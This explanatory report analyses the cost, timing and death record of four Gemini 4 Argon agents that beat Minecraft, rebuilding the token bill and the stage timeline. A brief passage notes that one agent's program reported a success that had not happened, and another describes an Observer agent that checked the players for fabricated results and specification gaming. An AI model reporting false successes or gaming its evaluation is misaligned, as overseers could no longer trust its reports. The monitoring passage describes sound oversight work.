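# The cost and reliability record of Google DeepMind's Minecraft agents

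## What the agents were asked to do and what was reported

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, collect materials and build things from them. Players don't have to finish it, and many never try, but its survival mode has a final opponent, the Ender Dragon, and beating the game means killing it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, reported that a team of four AI agents had beaten the game without human help. Each agent was a language model that repeatedly acted, read the result and decided what to do next. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe the run in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* and say that, to their knowledge, it is the first of its kind. It lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes, from the agents' first program to the dragon's defeat. The agents used Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026)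 presented in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October as Google's latest frontier model.

The agents' record interests people who don't play Minecraft because the game is a long-horizon task, meaning it takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, over hours or days. Faldor and colleagues argue that complex software engineering and business tasks require the same abilities. To use the record as evidence for that, readers need to know what difficulties the agents faced and how much help they had.

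### From bare hands to the dragon

A new player starts with only "bare blocky hands", according to *Spawning and dying*, a page on Minecraft's official site. Faldor and colleagues divide the progression from there to the end of the game into thirteen steps: stone tools, iron tools, a bucket, flint and steel, a Nether portal, a Nether fortress, ender pearls, blaze rods, Eyes of Ender, the stronghold, the End, the ten crystals and the Ender Dragon.

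The first four belong to the Overworld, which has forests, caves and villages. Stone tools let a player mine iron, which is used to make better tools, buckets, and flint and steel for lighting fires. A bucket carries water and lava, which form obsidian where they meet. Lighting an obsidian frame opens a portal to the Nether, a second dimension full of lava and hostile creatures. Monsters called blazes live in Nether fortresses and drop blaze rods. Ender pearls come from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport. A player combines powder from a blaze rod with one pearl to make an Eye of Ender. When thrown in the Overworld, the eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground structure with a portal frame that takes twelve eyes. The portal leads to the End, the dragon's dimension, where ten crystals on obsidian pillars keep restoring the dragon's health.

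Not every one of the thirteen steps depends on the one before it. Pearls and blaze rods can be collected in either order, and this team went after both at once. Players also do not have to destroy all ten crystals, although a dragon that keeps healing is very hard to kill. Faldor and colleagues also write of "thousands of dependent steps", presumably meaning single programs or actions, since they list only thirteen milestones.

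### Death and difficulty

A player has 20 health points and dies when they run out. It then drops everything it was carrying, according to the gaming site Sportskeeda. The Minecraft Wiki, a player-written encyclopedia, says it reappears beside the bed in which it last slept or, if it has none, where it first entered the world. The dropped items vanish after five minutes. The Global Gaming's *How Long Does It Take For Items To Despawn In Minecraft?* adds that fire and lava destroy items at once, and that the five-minute timer stops while no player is near enough for the game to keep that area loaded. A teammate close to the spot can therefore rescue the items but also keeps the timer running.

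The team's losses show that keepInventory, a server setting that lets players keep their belongings when they die, was off. Still, in the mode the agents played, a player who dies loses only equipment and time. Portals stay open, chests keep their contents, and players can die any number of times. The agents did not play in Minecraft's Hardcore mode, where each player has one life and can no longer complete the task after dying.

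They played on Easy, the second of four difficulty settings. The lowest, Peaceful, removes most monsters, blazes among them, so a player cannot make Eyes of Ender there at all. On Easy the monsters appear and attack, but they hurt less. *Difficulty*, a recent version of the wiki's article on the subject, has the rule as a formula. If an attack costs a player D health points on Normal, then on Easy it costs

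min(D, 0.5 × D + 1),

that is, half the Normal damage plus one point, and never more than the Normal damage. The upper limit matters only for very weak monsters. Mojang's *Silverfish do more damage to players on easy difficulty than on normal*, an old entry in the bug tracker of the company that makes the game, concerns a small monster whose single point of damage the formula had raised to 1.5. Mojang has since fixed this.

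Playing on Easy instead of Normal greatly reduces the damage from strong monsters. A zombie's hit drops only from 3 points to 2.5, but a direct hit from the dragon does 6 points on Easy, 10 on Normal and 15 on Hard, according to the Minecraft Wiki. A player without armor and in full health can survive three such hits on Easy and one on Normal. By the wiki's formulas, monsters sometimes appear with armor or enchanted weapons on Normal, but never on Easy. Falls, drowning and lava do the same damage on every setting.

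Faldor and colleagues name a second advantage of Easy, that hunger cannot kill a player. Hunger alone cannot kill on Normal either, only on Hard. It stops reducing health at 10 points on Easy and at 1 point on Normal, where the next arrow would kill the player.

### How an agent plays

Each agent controlled one character in the game, or player. The four players had the names auratian, bulicame, gyldenia and janesick.

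Each agent controlled its player by writing short JavaScript programs, without seeing the screen or pressing keys. A program might make the player walk to a certain spot and dig out all the iron ore nearby. Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets software control a Minecraft character, turned the program into game actions such as walking, digging, crafting or attacking. When the program finished or reached a time limit that the agent could choose (60 seconds by default), the agent received text with the player's position, health and inventory, whatever the program had found, or the error that had stopped it. The agent then wrote the next program. Each agent repeated this cycle about 700 times on average before the win, and the median program ran for 33.5 seconds.

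The game does not pause while a language model generates a response. A player stayed where one program had left it until the next began, unless code from an earlier program was still running in the background. Agents could set up such background code because values and functions that one program stored stayed available to the next. Programs could not start other processes on the game server or write files there.

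One turn of the loop usually took several model calls, each consisting of one request to the language model and its response. The four agents made roughly 24,000 calls for 2,783 programs, or between eight and nine per program. They also had work to do besides writing game code. Each was a copy of the general-purpose coding agent that Google DeepMind also uses for software work, and ran on its own cloud machine with a code workspace, a command line, file editing and web search. None of the programs contacted the internet, and Faldor and colleagues found no mention of a web source in the programs, the players' chat or the monitoring report. They do not report how many web searches the agents themselves made, which would show more directly whether the agents used the web.

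Mineflayer also gave the agents information that no human player has. A program can read the exact type and position of the blocks around its player, including blocks behind solid rock that a human would have to dig to find. It can also read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behavior phase. A pathfinding plugin works out routes around obstacles. Faldor and colleagues put these advantages first among the limits of their result, and write that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

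Mineflayer contains no strategy, however. The agents had to decide what to do and in what order, and they could draw on what Gemini 4 Argon had learned in training, which includes a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer. The developers also acknowledge this. The run tests whether agents can keep turning such knowledge into working code for more than a day, not whether they could learn an unfamiliar game.

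### Instructions, memory and monitoring

The developers told the agents about the game in one paragraph, which Faldor and colleagues print with part of the middle omitted. The agents were to defeat the Ender Dragon, starting from where they entered the world. This was their only goal, and they could use any means allowed in survival mode. They were to divide the work as they saw fit. A separate note listed the team's members. The agents also received a technical description of the environment, which explained how to run code, how the chat worked and where to find the server's log and Mineflayer's documentation, but gave no advice on playing.

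The agents' remaining instructions were the same ones this coding agent receives in any environment. The developers asked the agents to look before acting and check the result afterwards, to test new tools on short tasks before trusting them, and to build better tools when working by hand proved slow or unreliable. The agents were also to write down mechanics and workarounds so that no obstacle would stop them twice, to report honestly, and to pursue the objective rather than exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation. Any judgment about how the team dealt with its mistakes should take into account that the developers required the agents to keep notes on lessons but left them to choose what to note and whether to act on it later.

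The notes went into a memory with two parts, one private to each agent and one open to the whole team. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when the history of a session grows too long, the agent condenses it and loses detail. The developers therefore asked the agents to save work in progress and next steps in memory beforehand.

The agents used the game's chat for quick exchanges. A message reached all players at once, but an agent read it only in the output of its next program, so an agent could see a warning late if its program was still running.

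A fifth agent, the Observer, also ran on Gemini 4 Argon but monitored the session without playing. It compared the players' claims with the record, published a live report, and looked for fabricated results and specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It could intervene only when the environment failed, such as when a tool broke, and never to correct the players' strategy. The Observer flagged no gaming, and the researchers found none in a sample of the logs they reviewed. The Observer's checks were useful but did not amount to an outside audit, because it used the same model as the players and followed the same developer's instructions.

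### The figures and where they come from

The evidence for the win is an entry in the server's log showing that bulicame earned the advancement "Free the End" 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. The game itself issues this award when the dragon is defeated, so the entry is better evidence than an agent's report. The developers had disabled cheat commands, no program used a server command, and no human gave input during the run, although researchers watched a live dashboard and could have stopped it. The server kept every program with its output, logged all chat and deaths, and saved the world every five minutes. After a failure it restarted from the latest save, so a crash could undo a few minutes of play.

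The table gives the main figures up to the win. The last row refers to tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure and bill language model use. A token is about a short word or part of one.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 27 h 14 min | Time from the first program to the dragon's defeat | Saved programs for the start, server log for the end |
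| 2,783 programs | Programs that the four agents ran | Saved programs |
| 229 messages | Chat messages that the four agents sent | Server log |
| 605 deaths | Deaths of all four players together | Server log |
| 22% of programs | Programs that ended in an error | Saved programs and their output |
| About 24,000 model calls | Requests that the four agents made to the model | Token counters |
| About $520 | The four agents' tokens at Google's introductory list price | Token counters, multiplied by the price |

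All of these numbers come from the developer, which built the model, set up the test and did the counting. A Tom's Hardware news story of 20 October 2026, *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, gives the time, programs, deaths and dollar cost in its headline, but these figures come from the paper and the story cites no second source.

The programs, messages and deaths are counts of recorded events, which anyone with access to the files could count again, while the $520 is an estimate that changes with the price list. The error rate amounts to about 610 programs, but an error here is a technical event, and some may have caused a delay of only seconds. The player can still die when a program runs without errors, and a program can also report a success that has not happened, as one of auratian's did.

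Readers have taken figures like these as signs of several different qualities. Efficiency is the money, time and attempts a result takes, and most of the table relates to it, including the hours, dollars, programs and model calls. Error recovery means getting back on course after a failure and not repeating it. The counts of deaths and failed programs are only a starting point for judging recovery, because they leave out what happened next. A total of 605 deaths could come from 605 different mistakes or from one mistake repeated 605 times, and a team would have learned a good deal more in the first case. Telling these cases apart requires following the order of events, and the saved programs and the 229 messages are more useful for that than the totals.

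Robustness is continued success when conditions change. No number in the table measures it, since the agents played in one world on one difficulty setting, although they passed through three dimensions with quite different dangers. Reliability is the probability of success when someone runs the same task again. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, the first they launched, so the only figure on reliability is one success in one attempt.

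## Checking the $520 estimate

Faldor and colleagues calculated the $520 by multiplying the four agents' token counts by Google's list price. They report the counts and Google publishes the price, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

### Rebuilding the bill

Providers charge separately for input tokens (the text sent to the model) and output tokens (the text it produces). Up to the win, the four agents' calls used about 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens. The output includes 4 million thinking tokens, which the model produces while working through a problem before it answers. About 91% of the input came from the context cache, which stores text from earlier calls. The model has already processed this text, so Google charges much less for it.

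Until 30 November 2026, Google charged $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Thinking tokens cost the same as other output. The table applies these prices to the token counts.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
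| New input | 121.5 million | $2.00 | $243 | 46% |
| Cached input | 1,228.5 million | $0.10 | $123 | 23% |
| Output, including thinking | 16 million | $10.00 | $160 | 30% |
| Total | 1,366 million | | $526 | |

Rounding explains the $6 difference from the published figure. A cached share between 90.5% and 91.5% rounds to 91%, and that range alone moves the total by about $13 in either direction. If the other two counts are also off by as much as their rounding allows, the total lies between $507 and $545. The 16 million tokens must already include the 4 million thinking tokens, because adding them separately would bring the total to about $566, which is too high for rounding to explain.

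So the dollar figure follows from the token counts. The counts themselves come from the session's own counters, and this calculation can't test them.

The estimate also assumes the lowest price for normal-speed requests, which applies to Google's global endpoint. Google charges 10% more for requests through other endpoints, which would bring the total to about $578. It lists no surcharge for very long requests to Gemini 4 Argon and no fee for writing text to the cache, although it plans to introduce a cache-writing fee for three other Gemini 4 models in January 2027.

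### Why the agents reread so much text

The agents averaged about 56,000 input tokens and fewer than 700 output tokens per call across roughly 24,000 model calls. That is about 84 input tokens for every output token.

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Each time an agent needs a decision, it must resend the model's instructions and the history so far, including earlier programs, their results and messages from teammates. A Google developer guide describes this as normal for AI workflows, which may pass the same tokens to a model "over and over".

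The amount of rereading grows faster than the history itself. Suppose an agent starts with S tokens of instructions and adds a tokens to its history with each call. After N calls, the model has read

N × S + a × N × (N − 1) / 2

input tokens in total. With 10,000 tokens of instructions, 1,000 tokens added per call and 100 calls, that makes 5.95 million tokens, although the last and longest request contains only 109,000. Doubling the number of calls to 200 would raise the total to 21.9 million.

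The agents limited this growth by condensing their histories. Each wrote about 3 million tokens on average, not counting its thinking, which is nearly three times the 1,048,576 tokens that Gemini 4 Argon can take in at once (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). An agent that kept everything would have exceeded that limit well before the dragon fight ended. The average request used only about 5% of the limit, so the agents probably condensed their histories long before they had to, which kept the cost down.

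The context cache makes the remaining repeated text cheap. It works on text that matches the start of an earlier request, so Google's *Gemini 2.5 Models now support implicit caching* advises developers to keep the start of each request the same and put new material at the end. An agent's history already has this form because each new step follows the previous ones. Google's developer guide also recommends sending similar requests within a short time, and each agent did so, making a call about every 16 seconds on average.

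The 9% of input that did not come from the cache is about 5,000 tokens per call. Some of it must have been new text, such as program results, documentation and chat. Some was probably old text that no longer matched the cache, because condensing a history changes the request near its beginning. The published totals do not separate the two.

Without caching, the same input would have cost $2,700 and the whole run about $2,860, more than five times the estimate. If the cache had supplied 80% of the input instead of 91%, the run would have cost about $808, and at 95% it would have cost about $423. The agents could have played exactly the same game in all of these cases, so using cost to compare two agents' efficiency requires accounting for how much of their input came from a cache.

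The discount also varies by provider and model. Google charges 5% of the normal input price for cached input to Gemini 4 Argon, but 10% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 10%, the Minecraft run would have cost about $649.

### The mistake of pricing every token as output

Only 1.2% of the Minecraft run's 1,366 million tokens were output, which is usually the most expensive kind. Pricing every token at the output rate of $10 per million would give about $13,700, or 26 times the correct figure of $520. This mistake is easy to make with headlines about long runs, which often give one large token count and no breakdown.

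A Hacker News discussion opened by alphabetting, *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, includes a similar calculation for a run in which Google's earlier model Gemini 3 Pro completed Pokémon Crystal. The user bbondo multiplied 1.88 billion tokens by the output price of $12 per million and asked whether the run had cost $22,560. Other users based their comments on that figure, and one wrote that the cost needed to fall a thousandfold before people could try this on their own games.

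Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* also gives the 1.88 billion tokens as a single total, and a duration of 17 days. The total cannot be all output, because the model would have had to write about 1,280 tokens per second for 17 days without a break, about 30 times the average rate of each Minecraft agent. It also had less time than that, since the original post, as quoted by a user in the discussion, mentions long periods of downtime.

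The number of turns also suggests that the token total includes input. Aigazine reports around 24,178 turns, which works out to about 78,000 tokens per turn. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a maximum output of 65,536 tokens per response. This is weaker evidence than the duration, because a turn may have involved more than one response. But an agent that sends its history with every request would easily reach 78,000 tokens per turn through input alone.

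The exact cost of the Pokémon run is impossible to calculate without a token breakdown, but the Minecraft run's proportions allow a rough estimate. Google's *Start building with Gemini 3* lists Gemini 3 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, for requests of up to 200,000 tokens. If 1.2% of the 1.88 billion tokens were output and Google charged full price for all the input, the run would have cost about $4,000. If 91% of the input instead came from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, it would have cost about $940. Both estimates are far below $22,560, and the difference between the two again comes entirely from caching.

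### What the same tokens cost now

The $520 estimate is out of date because Google doubled all three of Gemini 4 Argon's token prices on 1 December 2026, to $4 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. The same tokens now cost about $1,040. Faldor and colleagues had already given that figure next to the $520. Tom's Hardware put only the lower figure in its October headline, when it was still correct.

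The increase was expected, because Google had called the lower prices introductory from the start. A table by the software developer Simon Willison listed both sets of prices while the lower one still applied. On Google Cloud, Google gave the discount by returning half of a customer's spending as credits, so a customer who repeated the run there in October would have spent about $1,040 and received about $520 back in credits for Google's services.

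Google also sells two slower services, flex and batch, at half price, according to *Flex inference*. Flex uses spare computing capacity, and Google aims to answer within 1 to 15 minutes but does not guarantee it. Batch answers can take up to 24 hours. Customers can also pay extra for priority. The table shows what the run's tokens would cost with each option at list prices.

| Service | Time to an answer | Until 30 November | From 1 December |
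|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Up to 24 hours | $263 | $526 |
| Flex | Target of 1 to 15 minutes | $263 | $526 |
| Normal | Seconds to minutes | $526 | $1,052 |
| Priority | Seconds | $947 | $1,893 |

Someone could still buy these tokens for about $520 by choosing flex or batch, but neither option suits Minecraft. Each agent made about 6,000 calls, most of which had to wait for the previous result. The calls alone would take 100 hours at one minute each, or more than two months at 15 minutes each, and monsters would keep attacking during the delays. Longer gaps between requests could also mean fewer matches in the cache. Without any caching, the run would cost about $2,860 even at the current half-price rates.

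The slower options make more sense for long tasks where nothing changes while the agent waits, such as working through a collection of documents. Anyone using the Minecraft bill to estimate the cost of such a task first needs to know how quickly the answers are required.

The effect of switching to a cheaper model is harder to predict. Gemini 4 Neon now costs 25% less per token than Argon, but a different model would write different programs and make different mistakes, so the token counts from this run would no longer apply. Willison similarly points out that Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon can differ in cost despite having the same prices, because Argon, according to Google, uses fewer tokens per turn.

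### What the estimate leaves out

The $520 covers the tokens used by the four playing agents up to the dragon's defeat. The largest omission that Faldor and colleagues priced is the rest of the session, which includes the Observer and the day of activity after the win. They estimate the total for the whole session at about $810, or $1,620 at the standard price.

The additional $290 covers both the Observer's monitoring and what the agents did after the win, with no breakdown between the two. The players ran only 56 more programs in that time, but the number of programs is a poor measure of token use because agents can also use tokens on notes, files and reports. A team repeating the run with the same monitoring should expect to pay between $520 and $810 for tokens at the introductory price. If the Observer used as many tokens during the run as the average player, it would have added about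 $130.

Several other costs do not appear in either total:

- **Computers.** The session needed five cloud machines, one for each agent, and the game server.
- **Web searches.** Google's own search service for Gemini models is free for the first 5,000 queries a month and costs $14 per thousand after that, so any searches the agents made probably cost little.
- **Staff time.** Researchers prepared the run, watched it and reviewed some of the logs. Other staff had built the coding agent beforehand.
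- **Google's cost of running the model.** Faldor and colleagues state that their figures are not the cost of serving it.

Staff time could easily cost more than the tokens, since a few days of a researcher's work cost more than $520. This matters less for a company that already has a suitable agent and wants to use it many times, because it can spread the setup cost over all its tasks.

The difference between the list price and Google's own cost matters when estimating how much computation the result took. Customers pay the list price, which Google can set above or below what it spends on chips and electricity. Google doubled its price for Argon from one day to the next without announcing any change in the model. Token counts are therefore a better basis than dollars for comparing this run with a later one on the same model, as long as new input, cached input and output are counted separately.

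Such estimates often omit the cost of failed attempts. This run was the first that the researchers launched, so there were no earlier failures to include. The $520 is therefore the full token cost of this success, but not the expected cost of another, which depends on how often the agents would win.

### Cost per hour, program and death

Dividing the bill by the reported totals gives a set of unit costs.

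| Unit | Number in the run | Introductory price | Standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the run | 27.2 | $19 | $38 |
| Hour of one player | 108.9 | $4.80 | $9.50 |
| Program | 2,783 | $0.19 | $0.37 |
| Model call | About 24,000 | $0.02 | $0.04 |
| Death | 605 | $0.86 | $1.72 |

The hourly figures are the most useful for planning. Running four similar agents for another day would cost about $460 at the introductory price or $920 at the standard price, if the agents make calls at the same rate and the cache works equally well. The cost per player is an average over the four, since Faldor and colleagues do not publish token counts for each player.

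The cost per program covers much more than writing a few lines of JavaScript, because the model also read an average of about 485,000 tokens per program, most of them from the cache. At 19 cents each, the roughly 610 programs that ended in an error would account for about $115, assuming a failed program cost as much as a successful one. But a typing mistake that stopped a program at once may have led to one more call, while a misunderstanding of the game could have led to many.

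The figure of 86 cents per death is even easier to misread because it is the entire bill divided by the number of deaths, so it includes the cost of mining iron, building portals and everything else the agents did while alive. If the agents had died half as often and used the same number of tokens, the cost per death would have doubled to $1.72, even though they would have played better.

The cost of a death would be that of the extra tokens an agent used because of it, for instance to walk back, recover its belongings or replace what it had lost. This must have varied a great deal. Janesick burned to death with twelve blaze powder that the team needed for the Eyes of Ender, and replacing such a loss takes many programs. At another point, all four players jumped into the void on purpose as a quick way home from the End, where the dragon was stuck, and those deaths may have saved tokens. Calculating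 the cost of a typical death would require matching the token counts of individual calls with the times of the deaths in the server log, but Faldor and colleagues publish only the totals.

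## Where the 27 hours went

The run cost about $19 an hour, so anyone hoping to repeat it for less needs to know which parts took longest. Faldor and colleagues report when a player first reached each of the thirteen steps. The gaps and shares in the table are calculated from those times.

| Step | First reached | Gap since previous step | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min | 6 min | under 1% |
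| Iron tools | 0 h 14 min | 8 min | under 1% |
| Bucket | 0 h 14 min | under 1 min | under 1% |
| Flint and steel | 1 h 04 min | 50 min | 3% |
| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min | 38 min | 2% |
| Nether fortress | 2 h 57 min | 1 h 15 min | 5% |
| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min | 9 min | 1% |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min | 1 h 11 min | 4% |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min | 6 h 26 min | 24% |
| Stronghold | 13 h 17 min | 2 h 34 min | 9% |
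| The End | 13 h 33 min | 16 min | 1% |
| Ten crystals | 26 h 34 min | 13 h 01 min | 48% |
| Ender Dragon | 27 h 14 min | 40 min | 2% |

Two steps took up about 71% of the run. The team took 6 hours and 26 minutes to get from its first blaze rods to its first Eye of Ender, because players lost blaze powder before they could bring it home. The team took 13 hours and 1 minute to get from entering the End to destroying the last crystal. The other eleven steps took 7 hours and 47 minutes together.

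The gap between two milestones measures how long the team waited for the next one, which can differ a lot from how long it worked on it. The first ender pearl came only nine minutes after the fortress, but players had been looking for both at the same time, and they went on collecting pearls for more than two hours. By five and a half hours into the run, they had 15 in a shared chest, three more than the portal needs. The team then waited five more hours for blaze powder, so collecting pearls faster would not have saved any time.

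The longest gap began with 8 hours and 21 minutes in the End during which the team completed no further steps. According to Faldor and colleagues, an agent realized about 21 hours into the run that the crystals were healing the dragon, and the team then destroyed all ten in 4 hours and 40 minutes. Counting back from the last crystal puts the start of that work at 21 hours and 54 minutes.

The agents defeated the dragon 13 hours and 41 minutes after first entering the End, which was half the run. Tom's Hardware reported that they spent about half the run fighting the dragon, but that time also included building a bridge and a staircase, climbing the pillars and making their way back after dying.

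### Acting and thinking

By the count of Faldor and colleagues, programs were running for about 40% of each player's time. In the other 60%, the agent read the last result, decided what to do and wrote more code. Four players over 27 hours and 14 minutes make 109 player-hours, and dividing those by 2,783 programs gives one program every 141 seconds per player:

- 40% of 141 seconds = about 56 seconds running the program
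- 60% of 141 seconds = about 85 seconds reading, thinking and writing

The average is fairly representative of all four players, since each ran between 646 and 735 programs. The 40% is approximate. The average program would have run for 49 seconds at 35% and 63 seconds at 45%.

All of these averages are well above the median of 33.5 seconds, so a minority of long programs must have taken up much of the running time. The shorter half of the programs ran for at most 33.5 seconds each, so the longer half must have averaged at least 79 seconds. That is more than the default limit of 60 seconds, so the agents must often have chosen a higher limit.

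The agents made eight or nine model calls in the 85 seconds between programs, or about 10 seconds per call if they made none while a program was running. Those 10 seconds include the time an agent spent acting on the model's answer, such as saving a note or looking something up in Mineflayer's documentation.

### What a faster model would change

A faster model shortens only the time between programs. If the agents had written the same programs with the same results, but everything between programs had gone k times as fast, the run would have taken

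27.2 × (0.4 + 0.6 / k) hours.

Doubling the model's speed would cut the total from 27 hours to 19, and quadrupling it would cut the total to 15. Even a model that answered instantly would have needed almost 11 hours, because the game runs at a fixed pace. A player walks a little over four blocks per second, so the 1.3 kilometers from the village to the stronghold take about five minutes on foot however quickly the agent writes the program. Ore takes time to smelt, and the game's rules determine when the dragon lands.

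The formula overestimates the savings from a faster model in one respect, because part of the time between programs went to tools and the network. It may also leave out some savings, because monsters keep attacking while an agent thinks. Shorter pauses might have prevented some deaths and the work of recovering from them, but estimating how many would require matching the time of each death to the programs around it.

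Better decisions could have saved as much time as a faster model. Doubling the model's speed would have cut about 8 hours and 10 minutes from the whole run. Going for the crystals on arrival in the End could have saved up to 8 hours and 21 minutes at the same speed, although the team would still have had to learn how to survive there. On long tasks, paying for faster responses helps most when an agent already knows what to do.

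### Server restarts

The server hosting the world restarted six times during the run, which paused the game for about 20 minutes in all. These pauses make up 1.2% of the total 27 hours and 14 minutes. Without them, the run lasted about 26 hours and 54 minutes.

The restarts may also have erased some play, because restarting after a failure undid everything since the last save, and saves were five minutes apart. If all six restarts followed failures, the team lost at most 30 minutes of progress, and probably about half that. Pauses and lost play together come to no more than 50 minutes, or 3% of the run, so the restarts cannot explain either of the two long gaps.

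Faldor and colleagues report that the run spans about 81 days in the game. A Minecraft day lasts 20 minutes, so 81 days take 27 hours. This is consistent with the game running at normal speed, without slowing down to give the agents more time to choose their actions.

### Estimated spending by stage

The published token total has no breakdown by stage, so the table gives a rough one for the $520 and $1,040 estimates by assuming that spending was proportional to time.

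| Stage | Time | Introductory price | Standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Nether portal | 1 h 42 min | $32 | $65 |
| Portal to first blaze rods | 2 h 35 min | $49 | $99 |
| Blaze rods to first Eye of Ender | 6 h 26 min | $123 | $246 |
| First eye to entering the End | 2 h 50 min | $54 | $108 |
| Entering the End to last crystal | 13 h 01 min | $249 | $497 |
| Last crystal to dragon's defeat | 40 min | $13 | $25 |

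On this assumption, the two long gaps cost about $370 of the $520. The 8 hours and 21 minutes in the End before the crystal work began would have cost about $160, five times as much as everything up to the Nether portal.

The true amounts could differ considerably. An agent uses few tokens while a long program runs and many when it has to work out why several short ones failed, so stages full of long walks probably cost less per hour than the table suggests, and stages full of debugging probably cost more. The cost also depends on the length of the agent's history and the share of it that comes from the cache. The session's token counters could be used to calculate the actual cost of each stage if they recorded when each call took place.

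### How long people take

Faldor and colleagues compare the run with two human times. The median time to finish Minecraft's main story is 45 hours on HowLongToBeat, a website where players report how long they took to finish a game. The speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes. The agents took 40% less time than the median and more than 230 times as long as the record.

The 45 hours come from people playing for fun. The Ringer's *Why no one knows how long video games are* explains that users sort their own times into three categories, and "Main Story" is for those who do only the minimum needed to finish. But Minecraft has hardly any story, and a player who kills the dragon may have spent most of those hours building a house or exploring caves. The Ringer adds that the fastest players tend to submit their times first, which makes early averages too low.

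HowLongToBeat's figures also vary widely. CBR, an entertainment news site, quotes a HowLongToBeat average of 90 hours to reach Minecraft's closing credits, and 535 hours at a leisurely pace. An average can be twice the median when some people take extremely long, and the two figures may also come from different dates. Compared with the 90-hour average, the agents would look more than three times as fast as people.

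The speedrun record is hard to compare with the agents' time because it is the best result from a huge number of attempts, while the agents' time comes from the first attempt in the first world. Speedrunners practice every stage and abandon one world after another until they get a promising one. Rhubarb (2025), in *The RSG speedrunning record is broken*, reports that the first run under seven minutes came after more than a year of attempts to beat the previous record. The agents also had no reason to hurry, since their only goal was to win.

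A four-player speedrun would be a better match for the agents than the solo record. *Minecraft: Java Edition Speedrunning Rules* puts teams in separate categories, including one for exactly four players. Playing on Easy doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the rules allow speedrunners to choose Easy too, though they bar Peaceful from the main categories.

An entry on the leaderboard site speedrun.com, *Cooperative Any% Glitchless in 44m 21s*, comes closer still. Two people beat the game together in a random world on Easy. It was one player's first day of cooperative speedrunning, and the other had started their first speedrun about five hours earlier. They had already finished two runs that day in about 1 hour and 15 minutes each. However, they were trying to be quick, and the newer speedrunner may not have been new to Minecraft. They also played the Bedrock Edition, while the agents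 played the Java Edition.

The table compares these times in elapsed hours and in player-hours, which add together the time each player spent. It treats the HowLongToBeat median as the time of one person playing alone.

| Who played | Players | Clock time | Player-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon agents | 4 | 27 h 14 min | 109 |
| HowLongToBeat median | 1 | 45 h | 45 |
| Cooperative speedrunning pair, first two finished runs | 2 | About 1 h 15 min | About 2.5 |
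| Same pair, third finished run | 2 | 44 min | 1.5 |
| Random-world record | 1 | Under 7 min | Under 0.12 |

The agents finished in less elapsed time than the human median but used 2.4 times as many player-hours. Compared with the pair's earlier runs, they took about 22 times as long and used 44 times as many player-hours. A program was running for only about 44 of the agents' 109 player-hours. That figure isn't comparable to the human median of 45 player-hours, which includes time spent thinking.

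None of these comparisons accounts for how the agents controlled their players. The agents had the advantage of locating ore behind solid rock, but they started a new program only every 141 seconds on average, while a person can react to an arrow or a ledge in less than a second. Some of the difference from the human pair therefore comes from the controls and not from the quality of the agents' decisions, but the two effects can't be separated in this run.

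For someone planning a similar project, clock time is the relevant measure when there is a deadline. Agents have an advantage here because they can play through the night, while a person who plays two hours a day needs more than three weeks to reach 45 hours. Player-hours matter more for the budget, because each additional agent uses its own tokens. Adding agents also shortens a run only where the work can be divided. During the five hours when the team had its pearls but lacked blaze powder, more agents hunting pearls would have increased the bill without getting the team to the End any sooner.

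## What the 605 deaths count

The four agents died 605 times before they won, and dying and coming back took up part of their 109 player-hours. News reports have treated the number as a mark against them. Tom's Hardware points out that they died this often "even on Easy". In *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, Hawking (2026) counts the deaths among the agents' failures at things that "humans would consider straightforward", though he adds that he has never taken up the game. Faldor and colleagues also list the deaths among the limits of their result, under the words "Many failures along the way".

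A Minecraft player can die by mistake, by bad luck or on purpose, and can lose hours of work or nothing at all. The total of 605 counts all of these deaths equally.

### How often the players died

The table divides the total by the other figures for the run.

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Whole team | 22 deaths an hour, or one every 2 min 42 s |
| Average player | 151 deaths, or one every 10 min 48 s |
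| Programs | One death for every 4.6 programs |
| Model calls | One death for about every 40 calls |
| Days in the game | 7.5 deaths a day for the team |

The average player therefore lived for a little over half a Minecraft day. Programs ran for about four and a half minutes of that time, and the agent spent the other six and a half minutes reading results, thinking or writing code.

The server restarts may have inflated the count slightly, because the server's log would still include any deaths from the play they erased. The restarts erased at most 30 minutes of play, which at the average rate would include about 11 deaths, or 2% of the total.

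### What killed them

Faldor and colleagues chart the deaths by cause and mark each one on a timeline with a separate line for every player. They write that most of the deaths were "to monsters" and that the dragon killed players 69 times, or 11% of the total.

"Most" of the 605 deaths means at least 303. If that includes the 69 caused by the dragon, other monsters killed players at least 234 times. All other causes, such as falls, fire, drowning and the void around the End's islands, account for at most 302 deaths.

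The dragon could kill only in the End, which the team's first player reached about halfway through the run, 13 hours and 41 minutes before the win. It caused 69 of the 605 deaths, or about five an hour over that period, less than a quarter of the team's average death rate for the whole run. Without those 69, the team still averaged almost 20 deaths an hour. The End as a whole may have been much deadlier than the dragon alone, since players can also fall off its islands or die fighting Endermen there.

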